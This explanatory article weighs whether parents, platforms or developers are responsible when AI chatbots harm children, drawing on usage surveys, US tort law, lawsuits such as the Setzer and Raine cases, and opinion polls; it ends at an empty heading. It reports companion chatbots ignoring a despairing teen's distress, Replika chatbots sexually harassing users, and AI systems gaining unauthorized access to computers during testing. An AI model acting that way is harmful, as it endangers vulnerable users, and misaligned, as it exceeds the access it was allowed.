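# Who gets blamed when a chatbot harms a child: parents, platforms or developers

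## Who can be blamed, and on what grounds

AI chatbots are programs that converse in text or speech, and most older children in the United States and Australia have now used one. Since 2024, some American families have sued chatbot companies over the death or injury of a child. The lawsuits set off a continuing public argument in which some people fault the parents for not supervising and others fault the companies that built or ran the product.

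The following case is a composite of features that recur in surveys and court complaints. A 14-year-old boy installs a companion app, a service whose chatbots act as friends, partners or fictional characters. He types in a false birth year, and the app asks for no other proof of age. For four months he talks most nights with a character another user wrote, a jealous older girlfriend. He tells it that he feels hopeless, and it stays in character and never points him towards help. He stops seeing his friends. In the spring he harms himself and goes to hospital. His mother knew he used ChatGPT for homework but had never heard of the companion app.

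This case can be described in two ways that don't conflict on the facts but differ on the main failure. Under the parental-responsibility framing, the main failure is a lack of supervision at home, and better supervision is the main remedy. He spent four months of late nights on a phone that his mother paid for and nobody at home checked. Under the product-liability framing, the main failure is in the product's design, testing or marketing. The company offered a simulated girlfriend to anyone who entered an old enough birth year, and it had no working plan for a user in despair.

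| | Parental-responsibility framing | Product-liability framing |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Supervision at home | Design, testing or marketing |
| Evidence that counts | What the parent knew, the rules for the phone, earlier signs of trouble | Chat logs, internal documents, safeguards the company considered and left out |
| Remedy | Closer oversight, parental controls, advice to families | Redesign, warnings, age assurance (checking or estimating whether a user is a minor) |
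| Who pays | The family, which bears the loss and the work of watching | The company, through damages, compliance costs or lost users |

Many people agree partly with each view, and some remedies fit both. Parental controls, which let parents limit or monitor a child's use, take the company engineering time to build and do nothing until a parent turns them on.

### How many children use chatbots, and how many parents know

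Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, with little visible effect. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports a separate Common Sense Media survey, puts use at 36% among 9-year-olds and 55% among 11-year-olds. In Australia, 78% of children aged 10 to 17 had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT by early 2026, according to *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,950 children for the country's online safety regulator. In Britain, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI of some kind, according to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption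 over creation* (2026).

Figures for companionship vary much more. Herbert and colleagues found that 8% of Australian children had used a companion app. The best-known American figure, from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), is 72% of teenagers. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions. The Australian researchers counted apps marketed as companions, while the American figure also includes teenagers who used ChatGPT or Claude as companions.

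Narrower questions give lower numbers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Ofcom found that 11% of British children used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. In the March 2026 American survey, 37% of the children who used AI had at some point discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children in the sample. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a higher figure, from a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds of those students used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, which would include a pupil anxious about a test. Between a tenth and a third seems a reasonable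 estimate of the share of children who have taken something personal to a chatbot, and most of them used a general-purpose assistant.

The mother in the example is fairly typical. Herbert and colleagues put the same question to parents and their children, and found that 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used a companion app. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 150 families from an opt-in online panel, but the gap is large. The obvious explanation is that far more of the parents had used an assistant themselves (87%) than a companion app (5%). American parents are less well informed even about ordinary chatbots. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers used them, while 51% of parents thought their teenager did and another 28% were unsure.

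Children often don't tell an adult when a chatbot shows them something inappropriate. In the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. In addition, 44% of children surveyed said no parent had ever talked to them about using AI safely. People who hold parents responsible will take these numbers as evidence that parents aren't doing enough. Those who favor product liability will conclude that companies shouldn't rely on parental guidance as a safeguard when it fails in about half of homes.

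### The parties

The boy and his mother are easier to identify than the companies on the other side. A developer trains the AI model or designs the chatbot, and a platform runs or distributes the service that gives a child access to it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, since it trains the model, designs the chatbot and runs the app. For Snapchat's My AI, Snap runs the service and other companies supply the underlying models. The company behind a small companion app may rent several models at once and write only the characters and the interface.

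When one company develops the model and another runs the platform, each can blame the other. The developer can say that it never saw the child, and the platform can say that it did not train the model. Australia's regulator, eSafety, reviewed four companion services and found gaps in their safeguards. Most relied on users to state their own age and did not consistently monitor the inputs and outputs of all the models they used, according to Digital Watch's *Australian regulator warns AI companions expose children to serious online risks*. eSafety found that most also failed to refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services.

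Parties further removed from the chatbot can also be blamed. App stores distribute the app, display its age rating and can enforce a parent's download limits. Investors and technology partners may have shaped the product through their money, computing power or code. Google, which licensed technology from Character.AI's maker and rehired its founders in 2024, became a defendant in the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user. Lawyers expect more claims of this kind. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that pleading a design defect opens the way to claims against several companies at once, from the company whose brand is on the app to alleged suppliers of components.

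Users who write the characters could also be blamed. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) draws on 2.1 million greetings, or opening messages, written by around a million users. It describes the site as both a social network and a chatbot service. A stranger, quite possibly another teenager, therefore set up the scene for a child's conversation. But most creators contributed little else. Only 33% of the characters in the sample had a long description, and 4% had a full definition, the field that holds most of the detail. The model wrote nearly everything after the greeting, so it is hard to put much of the blame on the creator.

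### Four things that "responsible" can mean

"The parents are responsible" can mean that they caused the harm, that they deserve moral blame, that they are legally liable or that they should prevent the next case. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but a good argument for one is often a poor argument for another.

To say that an act or omission caused a harm is to say that the harm would not have happened, or would have been less severe, without it. A harm can have several causes, and in the example the boy's low mood, the character's replies and the unchecked phone may all have been necessary. Research on whole populations gives only limited help in identifying them. Students in the JED Foundation survey who used AI while in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts, but its research director told NPR that the data cannot show whether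 AI use contributes to distress or distressed students seek out AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider literature and found mostly one-off surveys, with signs that influence may run in both directions. One of the few studies to follow adolescents over time, conducted in China, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but that dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. Even if a chatbot is harmless on average, it could still have made things much worse for this boy, and his chat logs are better evidence of whether it did than any survey.

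Even for someone who helped cause a harm, moral blame depends on what they knew or should have known, and on what they could reasonably have done. The stranger who wrote the girlfriend character helped bring about the conversation but probably deserves no blame for the injury. Whether the mother is to blame depends on whether she should have known about the app. The survey figures are relevant here, because it is hard to call ignorance a serious personal failing when more than half of parents in the same position share it. Whether the company is to blame depends on whether its staff had seen conversations like this before and left the design unchanged.

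Legal liability is a court's finding that a party must pay or change its conduct. It can exist without moral blame, as under strict liability, and much moral blame never reaches a court. Parents may be blamed morally for the harm, but in most of these lawsuits they are the plaintiffs.

Someone who did nothing wrong can still be responsible for preventing future harm. Schools, for example, can help prevent the next case whether or not they had any part in the last one, because 44% of the young AI users in the March 2026 survey had used AI on a school device. American law partly protects this distinction between responsibility for prevention and blame for past harm. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff may not use a safety fix that a company made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Without such a rule, a company would have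 a reason to leave a dangerous feature unchanged until the trial was over.

### The legal terms

Most of the lawsuits rest on a few claims. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes how families have pleaded them. In a design defect claim, families allege that the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. In a failure to warn claim, they allege that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users or parents. In a negligence claim, they allege that a party owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), breached it, and so caused an injury.

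Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for injuries the product causes, however much care the maker took. Families plead both strict liability and negligence where they can. According to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege design defect and failure to warn under both theories.

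Strict liability normally applies only to products, so there is a lot of argument about whether a chatbot is one. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, calls it unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), a federal court in Florida held in the Setzer case that the Character.AI app is a product where the alleged defect lies in the app's design rather than in the ideas or expression within it.

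A family can still win a negligence case if a court rules that a chatbot is not a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, point to the social media litigation, where a California court ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in design and operation. The family has to prove more in a negligence claim, because it must show what a reasonable company would have done differently.

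Companies can defend themselves by arguing misuse, meaning that the harm came from use they had forbidden or could not foresee, such as use by a 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult. They can also invoke Section 230, a US law from 1996 that shields online services from liability for content that others supply, which is why forums are rarely held liable for their members' posts. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the reply. If a user wrote the chatbot's character, however, the company can argue that some of the content came from someone else.

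Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility by percentage and adjusts damages to match. States apply the rule differently, and some award nothing to a plaintiff whose own share of the fault passes about half. In many states, a company sued by a parent can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to that parent, and the court reduces the parent's damages by whatever share the jury assigns.

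## The arguments for holding companies or parents responsible

Most arguments about how a jury should divide fault between a company and a parent concern who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it.

### Novels, video games and chatbots

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues, a group of ethicists based mainly at Oxford, make a detailed case for blaming companies. They treat a companion chatbot as a fictional character that the user and the software make up together. They argue that users usually know the chatbot isn't a person but are moved by it anyway, as readers are by a novel. The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose publication led to reports of suicides among young men. If Goethe was not to blame for those deaths, it isn't obvious why a chatbot company should be blamed for similar ones.

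The paper uses a modest standard of moral responsibility, under which the maker of a thing is responsible for harm arising from it if a reasonably prudent maker could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. The paper then compares three kinds of fiction.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker decides | Every word | Rules, setting and storylines | The starting personality and the limits on replies |
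| What the maker can change after release | Nothing in copies already sold | Rules and features, through updates | Personality, safeguards and permitted topics, at any time |
| What the maker can see of its use | Very little | Mostly patterns across many players | Individual conversations |
| What the user contributes | An interpretation | Choices within the rules | A large part of the story |
| Natural stopping points | Ends of chapters | Levels and missions, in most games | None |

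Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company is no less responsible than a novelist, even though the novelist chooses every word and the company can't predict the next reply, because the company can still act once trouble appears. Goethe could revise a second edition but could do nothing about the copies people already owned. A chatbot company can monitor single conversations as they happen and then change the product for everyone. Riot Games, which runs the online game *League of Legends*, already tracks abusive behavior among players and intervenes automatically. After chatbots on the companion app Replika sexually harassed users, the company behind it cut back their capacity for erotic roleplay.

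Voinea and colleagues also object to how companies design these chatbots, which they call "leaky" fiction. A novel's covers and chapters separate it from real life, but a companion chatbot appears in a messaging window much like the one a teenager uses with friends, recalls earlier conversations, and may tell him that it missed him. The researchers presume that companies design chatbots this way because it keeps users coming back. They count children and teenagers among the users most likely to confuse the story with real life. If they are right, a company can't easily excuse itself by saying that everyone knows the characters are made up.

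The argument from control is strongest against a company that both builds and runs its chatbot. It is weaker against a developer that rents its model to someone else's app and may never see the conversations. Monitoring is also imprecise, as automated tools reportedly struggle with sarcasm and context. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about 8 million false alarms a week, or between six and seven for every real case. That would be intolerable if each alarm sent the police to someone's door, but it would matter much less if the chatbot only dropped its character and gave a helpline number.

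Voinea and colleagues don't weigh the responsibility of parents, but by their standard, a parent who could have foreseen this kind of harm and taken steps against it would be responsible too. They give companies a share of the blame but don't settle how large it should be.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Under a well-known principle of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when more than one party could have prevented a harm, the one who could have done so most cheaply should pay for it. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* credits the principle to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important work of tort theory in fifty years.

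The first step in applying the test to the 14-year-old boy described earlier is to list the precautions each side could have taken. His mother could have turned on a setting that makes him ask before installing an app, or read his conversations every week. The developer could have checked his age, or built the character to break off and refer him to help when he wrote that he felt hopeless.

The next step is to compare what each precaution costs with how much harm it prevents. In an invented example, an app has 100,000 teenage users, and without precautions 10 of them come to serious harm each year.

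- The developer spends $2 million a year on detecting distress and responding to it. This prevents 5 of the 10 harms, at $400,000 each.
- Every family spends an hour a week reading conversations. If an hour is worth $20, that comes to $104 million a year. It prevents 8 harms, at $13 million each.
- Every family spends ten minutes, once, turning on download approval. That costs about $333,000 and prevents 4 harms, at roughly $83,000 each.

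On these numbers, parents are the cheapest avoiders when the precaution is blocking the app, and the developer is when the precaution is watching what happens inside it. Real figures could change the order, but the gap between the first two precautions is large because the developer builds its safeguard once for everyone, while parents have to repeat their work in every home.

Finally, it matters whether the party will take the precaution. Even with download approval turned on, a child can reach many chatbots through a browser or a school laptop. If only a quarter of families use the setting, it prevents one harm instead of four, and the developer's safeguard is then the cheapest remaining way to prevent many of the other harms.

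Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to use this test to decide whether AI counts as a product at all. A Florida court has already reasoned similarly in a suit by a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver. It treated the Lyft app as a product partly because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk. Sharkey also uses the test against developers who blame the companies that build on their models. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others would later add to its equipment. On that reasoning, a developer that knows a companion app is using its model to play romantic partners for teenagers can't simply blame the app's maker.

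### What parents know and control

Sperry (2023), in *A Coasean Analysis of Online Age-Verification and Parental-Consent Regimes*, uses the same test to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that parents and teenagers acting together are the least-cost avoiders of harm from social media. Parents pay for the phone and can use cheap tools to limit it. They can also set different rules for each child, letting one use an app for homework and keeping a more fragile sibling off it. A company that carried the whole burden might find it easier to exclude teenagers, who would then lose the benefits along with the risks. Sperry works at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank whose funders include companies with interests on both sides of such questions. In a later court brief on a law about phone apps, ICLE describes parents and minors as the least-cost avoiders of harms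 from smartphones generally.

Sperry's worry about exclusion has some support, since Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended chat, though that doesn't show that teenagers lost anything valuable. But the argument about cost doesn't carry over well from social media to chatbots. To remove harmful posts, a social network must judge what millions of strangers have written, while a chatbot company controls the system that writes the replies. Even for social media, the think tank qualifies its argument. Truth on the Market's *Minor Matters in Cyberspace* (2023), by an ICLE author, says platforms may be the least-cost avoiders "in many instances", and ICLE's *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* says they are sometimes better placed to monitor and control harms.

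Parents have less control over a child's device than it may seem. Sewell Setzer's parents confiscated his phone some days before he died, but he found it, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025). He still reached the chatbot, although his parents had taken about the firmest step that people who hold parents responsible expect of a family.

Parents know things about their children that no company does. *Human Problems*, a Techdirt essay by four legal scholars, draws on the complaint and press reports to list signs of trouble in Setzer's life, including anxiety and depression, withdrawal from teachers and peers, chronic lateness and lack of sleep. The adults around a child are much better placed than a company to notice such signs, though they may take them for ordinary adolescence. But parents may not see the chats themselves. According to the complaint,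 as the essay describes it, Setzer had raised suicide with the chatbot before, and the system promptly halted those exchanges. If so, the company's software could detect the subject.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* concludes that parents shouldn't "shoulder the burden of unsafe product design". That seems right for dangers that arise inside a conversation. It is less persuasive for late-night phone use in a child's bedroom, which a parent can deal with better than any developer.

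### Whether a chatbot can cause a suicide

The same Techdirt essay argues that families will struggle to prove causation. Suicide usually has several causes, and the authors mention childhood trauma, isolation, bullying and scarce mental health care. They accept that some families might show that the death would not have happened without the company's conduct. But a plaintiff must also show proximate cause, a connection close enough for the law to treat it as meaningful. The authors think the many other influences will usually make this connection too weak, and they call such claims "a stretch".

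However, the law does not require a defendant's conduct to be the only cause of a harm, and proximate cause depends heavily on what the defendant could foresee. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain between a defendant's negligence and a death, but they make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to guard against that risk. A company that has seen many teenagers tell its characters they want to die will find it hard to argue that a later suicide was unforeseeable. In the social media case over Instagram and YouTube, the jury found the companies negligent even though they could also point to other causes of a young user's troubles.

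The essay's broader concern is that blaming technology draws attention away from underfunded school counseling and closed community centers. That could happen, but a verdict against a chatbot company doesn't reduce a school's budget. The argument is also a poor basis for blaming parents instead, because a suicide with too many causes to blame on a company also has too many to blame on a parent. The essay also acknowledges that parents can't fix failures of government and society.

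### Whether liability would deter useful products

Some opponents of liability accept that chatbots can cause harm but fear the effect of making companies pay for it. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an epistemological arrogance" in strict liability for AI, because it presumes that courts can weigh all its consequences. When a court hears an injured child's case, it doesn't see the people the same system helped. Suppose a chatbot steers 20 teenagers a year away from hurting themselves and contributes to 5 injuries. Under strict liability, the company pays for the 5 injuries and collects nothing for the 20 teenagers it helped, so it might withdraw a product that makes teenagers safer overall. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for AI partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the company and its customers.

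In design defect claims, most courts already weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. Sharkey explains that strict liability in its full form now applies mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Courts judging a design often compare it with an alternative. If a chatbot that dropped its romantic character when a user was in despair would still help the 20 and would injure only 1, the company could keep the product and change the character. The reply is weaker in California and Florida, where a plaintiff can also argue that a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, a test that gives a jury less reason to consider the 20.

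McGinnis's point about what courts can know can also be used to support strict liability. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes the view of the economist Mario Rizzo, who favors strict liability because it requires courts to know less. Unlike a judge in a negligence case, a judge applying strict liability doesn't have to estimate social costs or decide what a company should have foreseen. Rizzo's argument addresses the concern about deciding single cases, but not the concern that strict liability, applied across thousands of cases, would drive good products off the market.

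How serious that worry is depends on which mistakes the law penalizes. The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies* objects that strict liability punishes many errors that are harmless to consumers and useful for innovation. Few people would count a child's injury among those errors. A company can also insure against the cost of that injury or spread it over millions of subscriptions, while a family can do neither. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, supports strict liability because it would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

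### Dividing $10 million

In its simplest form, Calabresi's test puts the whole cost on one party. Comparative fault lets a jury divide the cost, and the result depends on the state. Adam Raine's parents sued in California, and Sewell Setzer's mother sued in Florida.

Suppose a 14-year-old dies and his mother, his only surviving parent, sues the company. The jury values her loss at $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the company for an unsafe design, 30% to the mother for poor supervision and 10% to the boy. It must judge the boy by what is reasonable for a child of his age. The company has to prove that the mother was negligent, and the death alone is not enough to prove it.

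California follows pure comparative fault, under which a plaintiff who is mostly at fault can still recover a reduced award. Its Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability three years later. Florida had a similar rule until March 2023, when it barred plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault for their own harm from recovering anything in most negligence and product liability cases. If the plaintiff's share is 50% or less, the company still pays its own percentage.

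In both states, a parent's negligence reduces what that parent can recover for a child's death, and the child's own fault reduces it further. The mother in this example therefore receives $6 million in either state, but other verdicts produce very different results.

| Company's fault | Mother's fault | Boy's fault | Award in California | Award in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | $6 million | $6 million |
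| 45% | 50% | 5% | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 44% | 51% | 5% | $4.4 million | Nothing |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | $2 million | Nothing |

If the boy's father also sued and had done nothing wrong, the mother's fault would not bar his claim, even in Florida. But the company would still owe him only its own percentage of most of the damages. The exception in California is economic losses, such as funeral costs, for which he could recover more than that percentage. These losses are usually a small part of the damages when a child dies.

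The jury in the first row found both that the product was unsafe and that supervision at home fell short. Neither finding weakened the other, though public argument usually treats them as rivals. In court the two sides argue over percentages of fault, and Florida's rule makes small shifts near an even split matter more. In the second row, one more point of blame on the mother would save the company $4.5 million, compared with $100,000 in California if that point came off the company's share. That gives a company in that position a strong reason to focus the trial on her.

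## What surveys find when people are asked who is responsible

When Canadians were asked who is primarily responsible if a chatbot harms a young person, 56% chose AI companies, 12% chose parents, 9% chose the young people themselves and 8% chose government. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians’ Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) reports these results from a nationally representative survey of 1,454 people, conducted from November 28 to December 7, 2025. Of the available surveys, it most directly measures whether the public holds companies or parents responsible.

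The centre gives its research question as "Who do Canadians believe should be held responsible for harm caused by AI chatbots?" Wording like this treats the chatbot as the cause of the harm, a point the two sides often dispute in court. Someone who thinks a depressed teenager would have come to harm anyway has no obvious answer to choose. The word "primarily" also covers a wide range of views. The 56% would include both a juror who assigned 60% of the fault to the company and 30% to the mother, as in the invented verdict above, and someone who thinks the mother did nothing wrong.

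The result may reflect attitudes to AI companies more than attitudes to children's safety. When Leger (2025) polled Canadians in August 2025 about harm from AI tools in general, 57% held AI companies primarily responsible, 18% the user and 11% the government. In Britain, YouGov asked about AI systems that had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during testing, and 56% put the most responsibility on the company that built and deployed the system. The companies' share hardly changes, although these harms have little in common. In the survey about young people, parents and young users together account for 21%, close to the 18% that Leger found for users. The comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently, but it suggests that people who blame parents would mostly blame the user if the question were not about young people.

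The term "AI companies" covers both developers and platforms, but people distinguish between them when given the choice. In 2024, YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. 54% blamed the company using the chatbot, and 26% blamed the chatbot's developer. If people reason the same way about a companion app, they will mostly blame the app's owner rather than the company whose model it uses.

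### What people fault parents for

A study of Moxie gives some idea of why people answer this way. Moxie was a talking robot, about a foot tall, that Embodied Inc. marketed as a companion for children. When the company shut the service down, videos of children sobbing and pleading to save their friend appeared on social media. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed four of these videos to 72 American adults and asked who bore responsibility. Respondents could tick several parties on a list, and they explained why each one they ticked was responsible and what it should do to prevent such suffering.

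People named the robot company most often, but also parents, developers, marketing teams and government. They faulted the company for its finances, for building a robot that couldn't work without the company's servers, and for designing and advertising it in a way that made children attached to it. They faulted parents for letting the attachment grow without limits and for not explaining that the robot wasn't alive.

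Respondents with children focused on how families handle a robot they already own. They thought parents shouldn't use it as a babysitter and should help a child cope with losing it, much as they would after a pet's death. They also suggested a gradual phase-out and access to a counselor. Respondents without children more often criticized the company's basic choices and the decision to buy the robot at all. One told parents to spend time with their children and let them meet other children, or get them a dog.

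Larger polls show a similar difference. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 58% of American adults without children under 18 thought it a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools, compared with 42% of parents. A parent who knowingly let a child use a companion app might therefore get less sympathy from jurors without children.

Yang and colleagues also found that Republicans emphasized parental duty while Democrats emphasized the company's failures, but they compared only 16 Republicans with 14 Democrats. The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each reason is. Its list gave respondents four options for blaming the industry (manufacturers, robot companies, developers and marketing teams) and one for blaming parents. Because the harm was grief at losing the robot, the study provides little evidence about how people judge a parent who never read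 a child's conversations.

### American polls on suing companies

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found 87% support for holding chatbot companies accountable. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 2,076 registered voters in February 2025. The question described a chatbot that encourages a user to harm themselves or others, said that the harm then occurs, and asked whether the company that created the chatbot should be held accountable. Among respondents, 68% strongly agreed and 19% somewhat agreed, though the underlying counts put the total at 86% because both percentages were rounded up. The question didn't mention children or parents. Respondents were also told what the chatbot did and that harm followed from it, the two points a company would contest hardest.

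The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* is more relevant to the lawsuits. In this YouGov poll of 2,000 voting-age Americans, 90% supported letting families sue an AI company whose products "contributed to" a child's suicide, addiction or similar harm. The party divide in the Moxie study almost disappears here, with 95% of Harris voters and 88% of Trump voters agreeing. The agree–disagree scale had no middle option, and only two people gave no opinion. In the Morning Consult poll, 7% gave no opinion on accountability, so the Institute's format probably led some unsure people to agree.

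Support is lower in DOAR's *Two-Thirds of Americans Support Liability for Chatbot-Related Suicides* (2026), which surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service. About two-thirds said companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. "Play a role" is a weaker description than "encourages", which may explain much of the gap. A California civil verdict needs the agreement of nine of twelve jurors. If jurors matched the survey, about four would start out unconvinced that the company was responsible, just enough to block a verdict against it if none changed their minds.

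DOAR also found that older people blamed companies more, while people who used AI regularly or knew it well blamed them less. These findings could reflect the same pattern, since younger people tend to use AI more. If familiarity itself makes people blame companies less, support for liability could fall as chatbots become more common.

None of this shows that people excuse parents. A right to sue lets a family go to court, where the company can still argue that the mother was negligent. Someone could support that right and then, as a juror in Florida, assign her 51% of the fault, in which case she would recover no damages.

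### Polls that offer parents as an answer

Two American polls on protecting children online seem to contradict each other, mostly because their questions differ. Rasmussen Reports' *Parents Must Protect Kids From Online Risks, Most Believe* (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,298 adults, found that far more respondents assigned responsibility to parents than to companies. Progressive Policy Institute's *Interested Parties Memo PPI App Store Age Verification Survey* (2025) found that almost all respondents agreed that platforms have a responsibility.

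| Poll | Question, in brief | Form of answer | Companies | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy | Who is primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people? | One party | 56% | 12% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Who has the most responsibility to protect children from dangerous material online? | One party | 21% | 59% |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Do social media platforms have a responsibility to keep inappropriate content from children? | Agree or disagree | 87% | Not an option |
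| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Should the company be accountable if its chatbot encourages harm and harm occurs? | Agree or disagree | 87% | Not an option |

The Canadian question was about blame for harm and Rasmussen's was about protection from it, so the same person could consistently name the company in answer to the first and parents in answer to the second. The Dais' *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (2025) asked the same people both kinds of question, though about social media in general. Respondents most often said that users were at fault for the rise in harmful content, but when asked who should fix online harms, 47% chose platforms and 21% chose government or political leaders.

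The type of company named in Rasmussen's question also matters. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) gives the wording from the previous year, when the results were almost the same. The three choices were the government, parents and "companies that provide Internet service", which many people would take to mean their broadband provider. Hardly anyone would blame a broadband provider for what a chatbot told a child. "Dangerous material" also suggests websites and videos more than a conversation. The poll is good evidence that Americans expect parents to supervise, but poor evidence of how they would divide responsibility between parents and chatbot companies.

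People can agree that platforms have a responsibility without taking any away from parents, so the 87% who agreed can't be read as a share of the blame. The same applies when people can choose several parties. In a survey of American and Australian families in spring 2026, the Family Online Safety Institute's *New Fosi Research* (2026) found that 91% of parents and 92% of children held parents responsible for children's online safety education. Among Americans, 42% also held teachers responsible, as did 64% of Australians. Most people would expect parents and teachers to handle education whatever they thought of technology companies, and only 27% of the parents considered those companies effective at protecting their children from harmful content.

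When surveys ask about the best remedy, people may also choose parental controls because they expect laws to fail. *Americans want kids shielded from the internet* (Gioino, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults in which 55% called parental controls and monitoring tools the best way to keep minors safe online, while one in five chose age-verification laws. But 85% also said current age-verification laws were too easy to get around, and many may have preferred parental controls for that reason, whatever they thought about who was to blame.

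### Who paid for the poll

The organizations that pay for these polls often have a stake in the answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for tighter rules on AI, and its *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies. The Family Online Safety Institute's members include Apple, Google, Snap and TikTok, and TikTok and a Disney grant program supported its survey. The survey announcement calls family conversation "the strongest online safety tool". By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Why We Need to Speak with One Voice on Children's Online Safety* emphasizes that parents feel they carry too much of the burden. It describes a survey of more than 9,500 parents in five countries, commissioned by a partnership of child-protection groups. Rasmussen pays for its own polls and sells subscriptions to the results. DOAR advises lawyers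 on litigation and has a commercial interest in showing that jury research is useful.

A survey's sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, because it can choose the question. The Institute for Family Studies asked whether Congress should prioritize guardrails protecting children from addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide, or stopping states from passing AI laws that could burden technology companies. Ninety percent chose guardrails. Supporters of a single national rulebook would probably have described the second option differently, perhaps as sparing small companies from fifty sets of rules.

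Survey sponsors also choose how to interpret the results. National Parents Union (2026) surveyed 1,511 parents of public-school children in February 2026 about what the law should require of chatbots.

- 86% wanted pop-up warnings before a chatbot shows minors content on sensitive topics.
- 85% wanted alerts to parents when a child discusses potentially harmful or illegal behavior.
- 84% wanted parents to be able to limit the topics a chatbot discusses with their child.
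- 79% wanted minors to need a parent's permission before using a chatbot.

In its *NPU Poll* (2026), the National Parents Union used these results to attack a federal bill that it said would let technology companies avoid responsibility. But three of the four proposals also give parents a role, so a company could cite the same numbers as evidence that parents want to supervise and only need better tools. Both readings are fair, because the questions cover what the law should require but not who is at fault when a safeguard fails. The permission requirement would also be hard to enforce without checking ages, which has less support. Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026) reports that only a little over half of American adults favor age verification for AI.

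In the Canadian survey, only 12% held parents primarily responsible for harm, yet at least 74% supported parental oversight as a safeguard. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025) found that 42% of American parents thought they could do better at managing their children's screen time. That is far from accepting blame for a child's death, but it suggests that many people who want companies to pay would still find something to criticize in how a family supervised its child. A poll could measure this by asking people to divide 100 points of fault between a named company and a particular parent, as a jury does, but none of these polls did.

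## Experiments on how people divide blame

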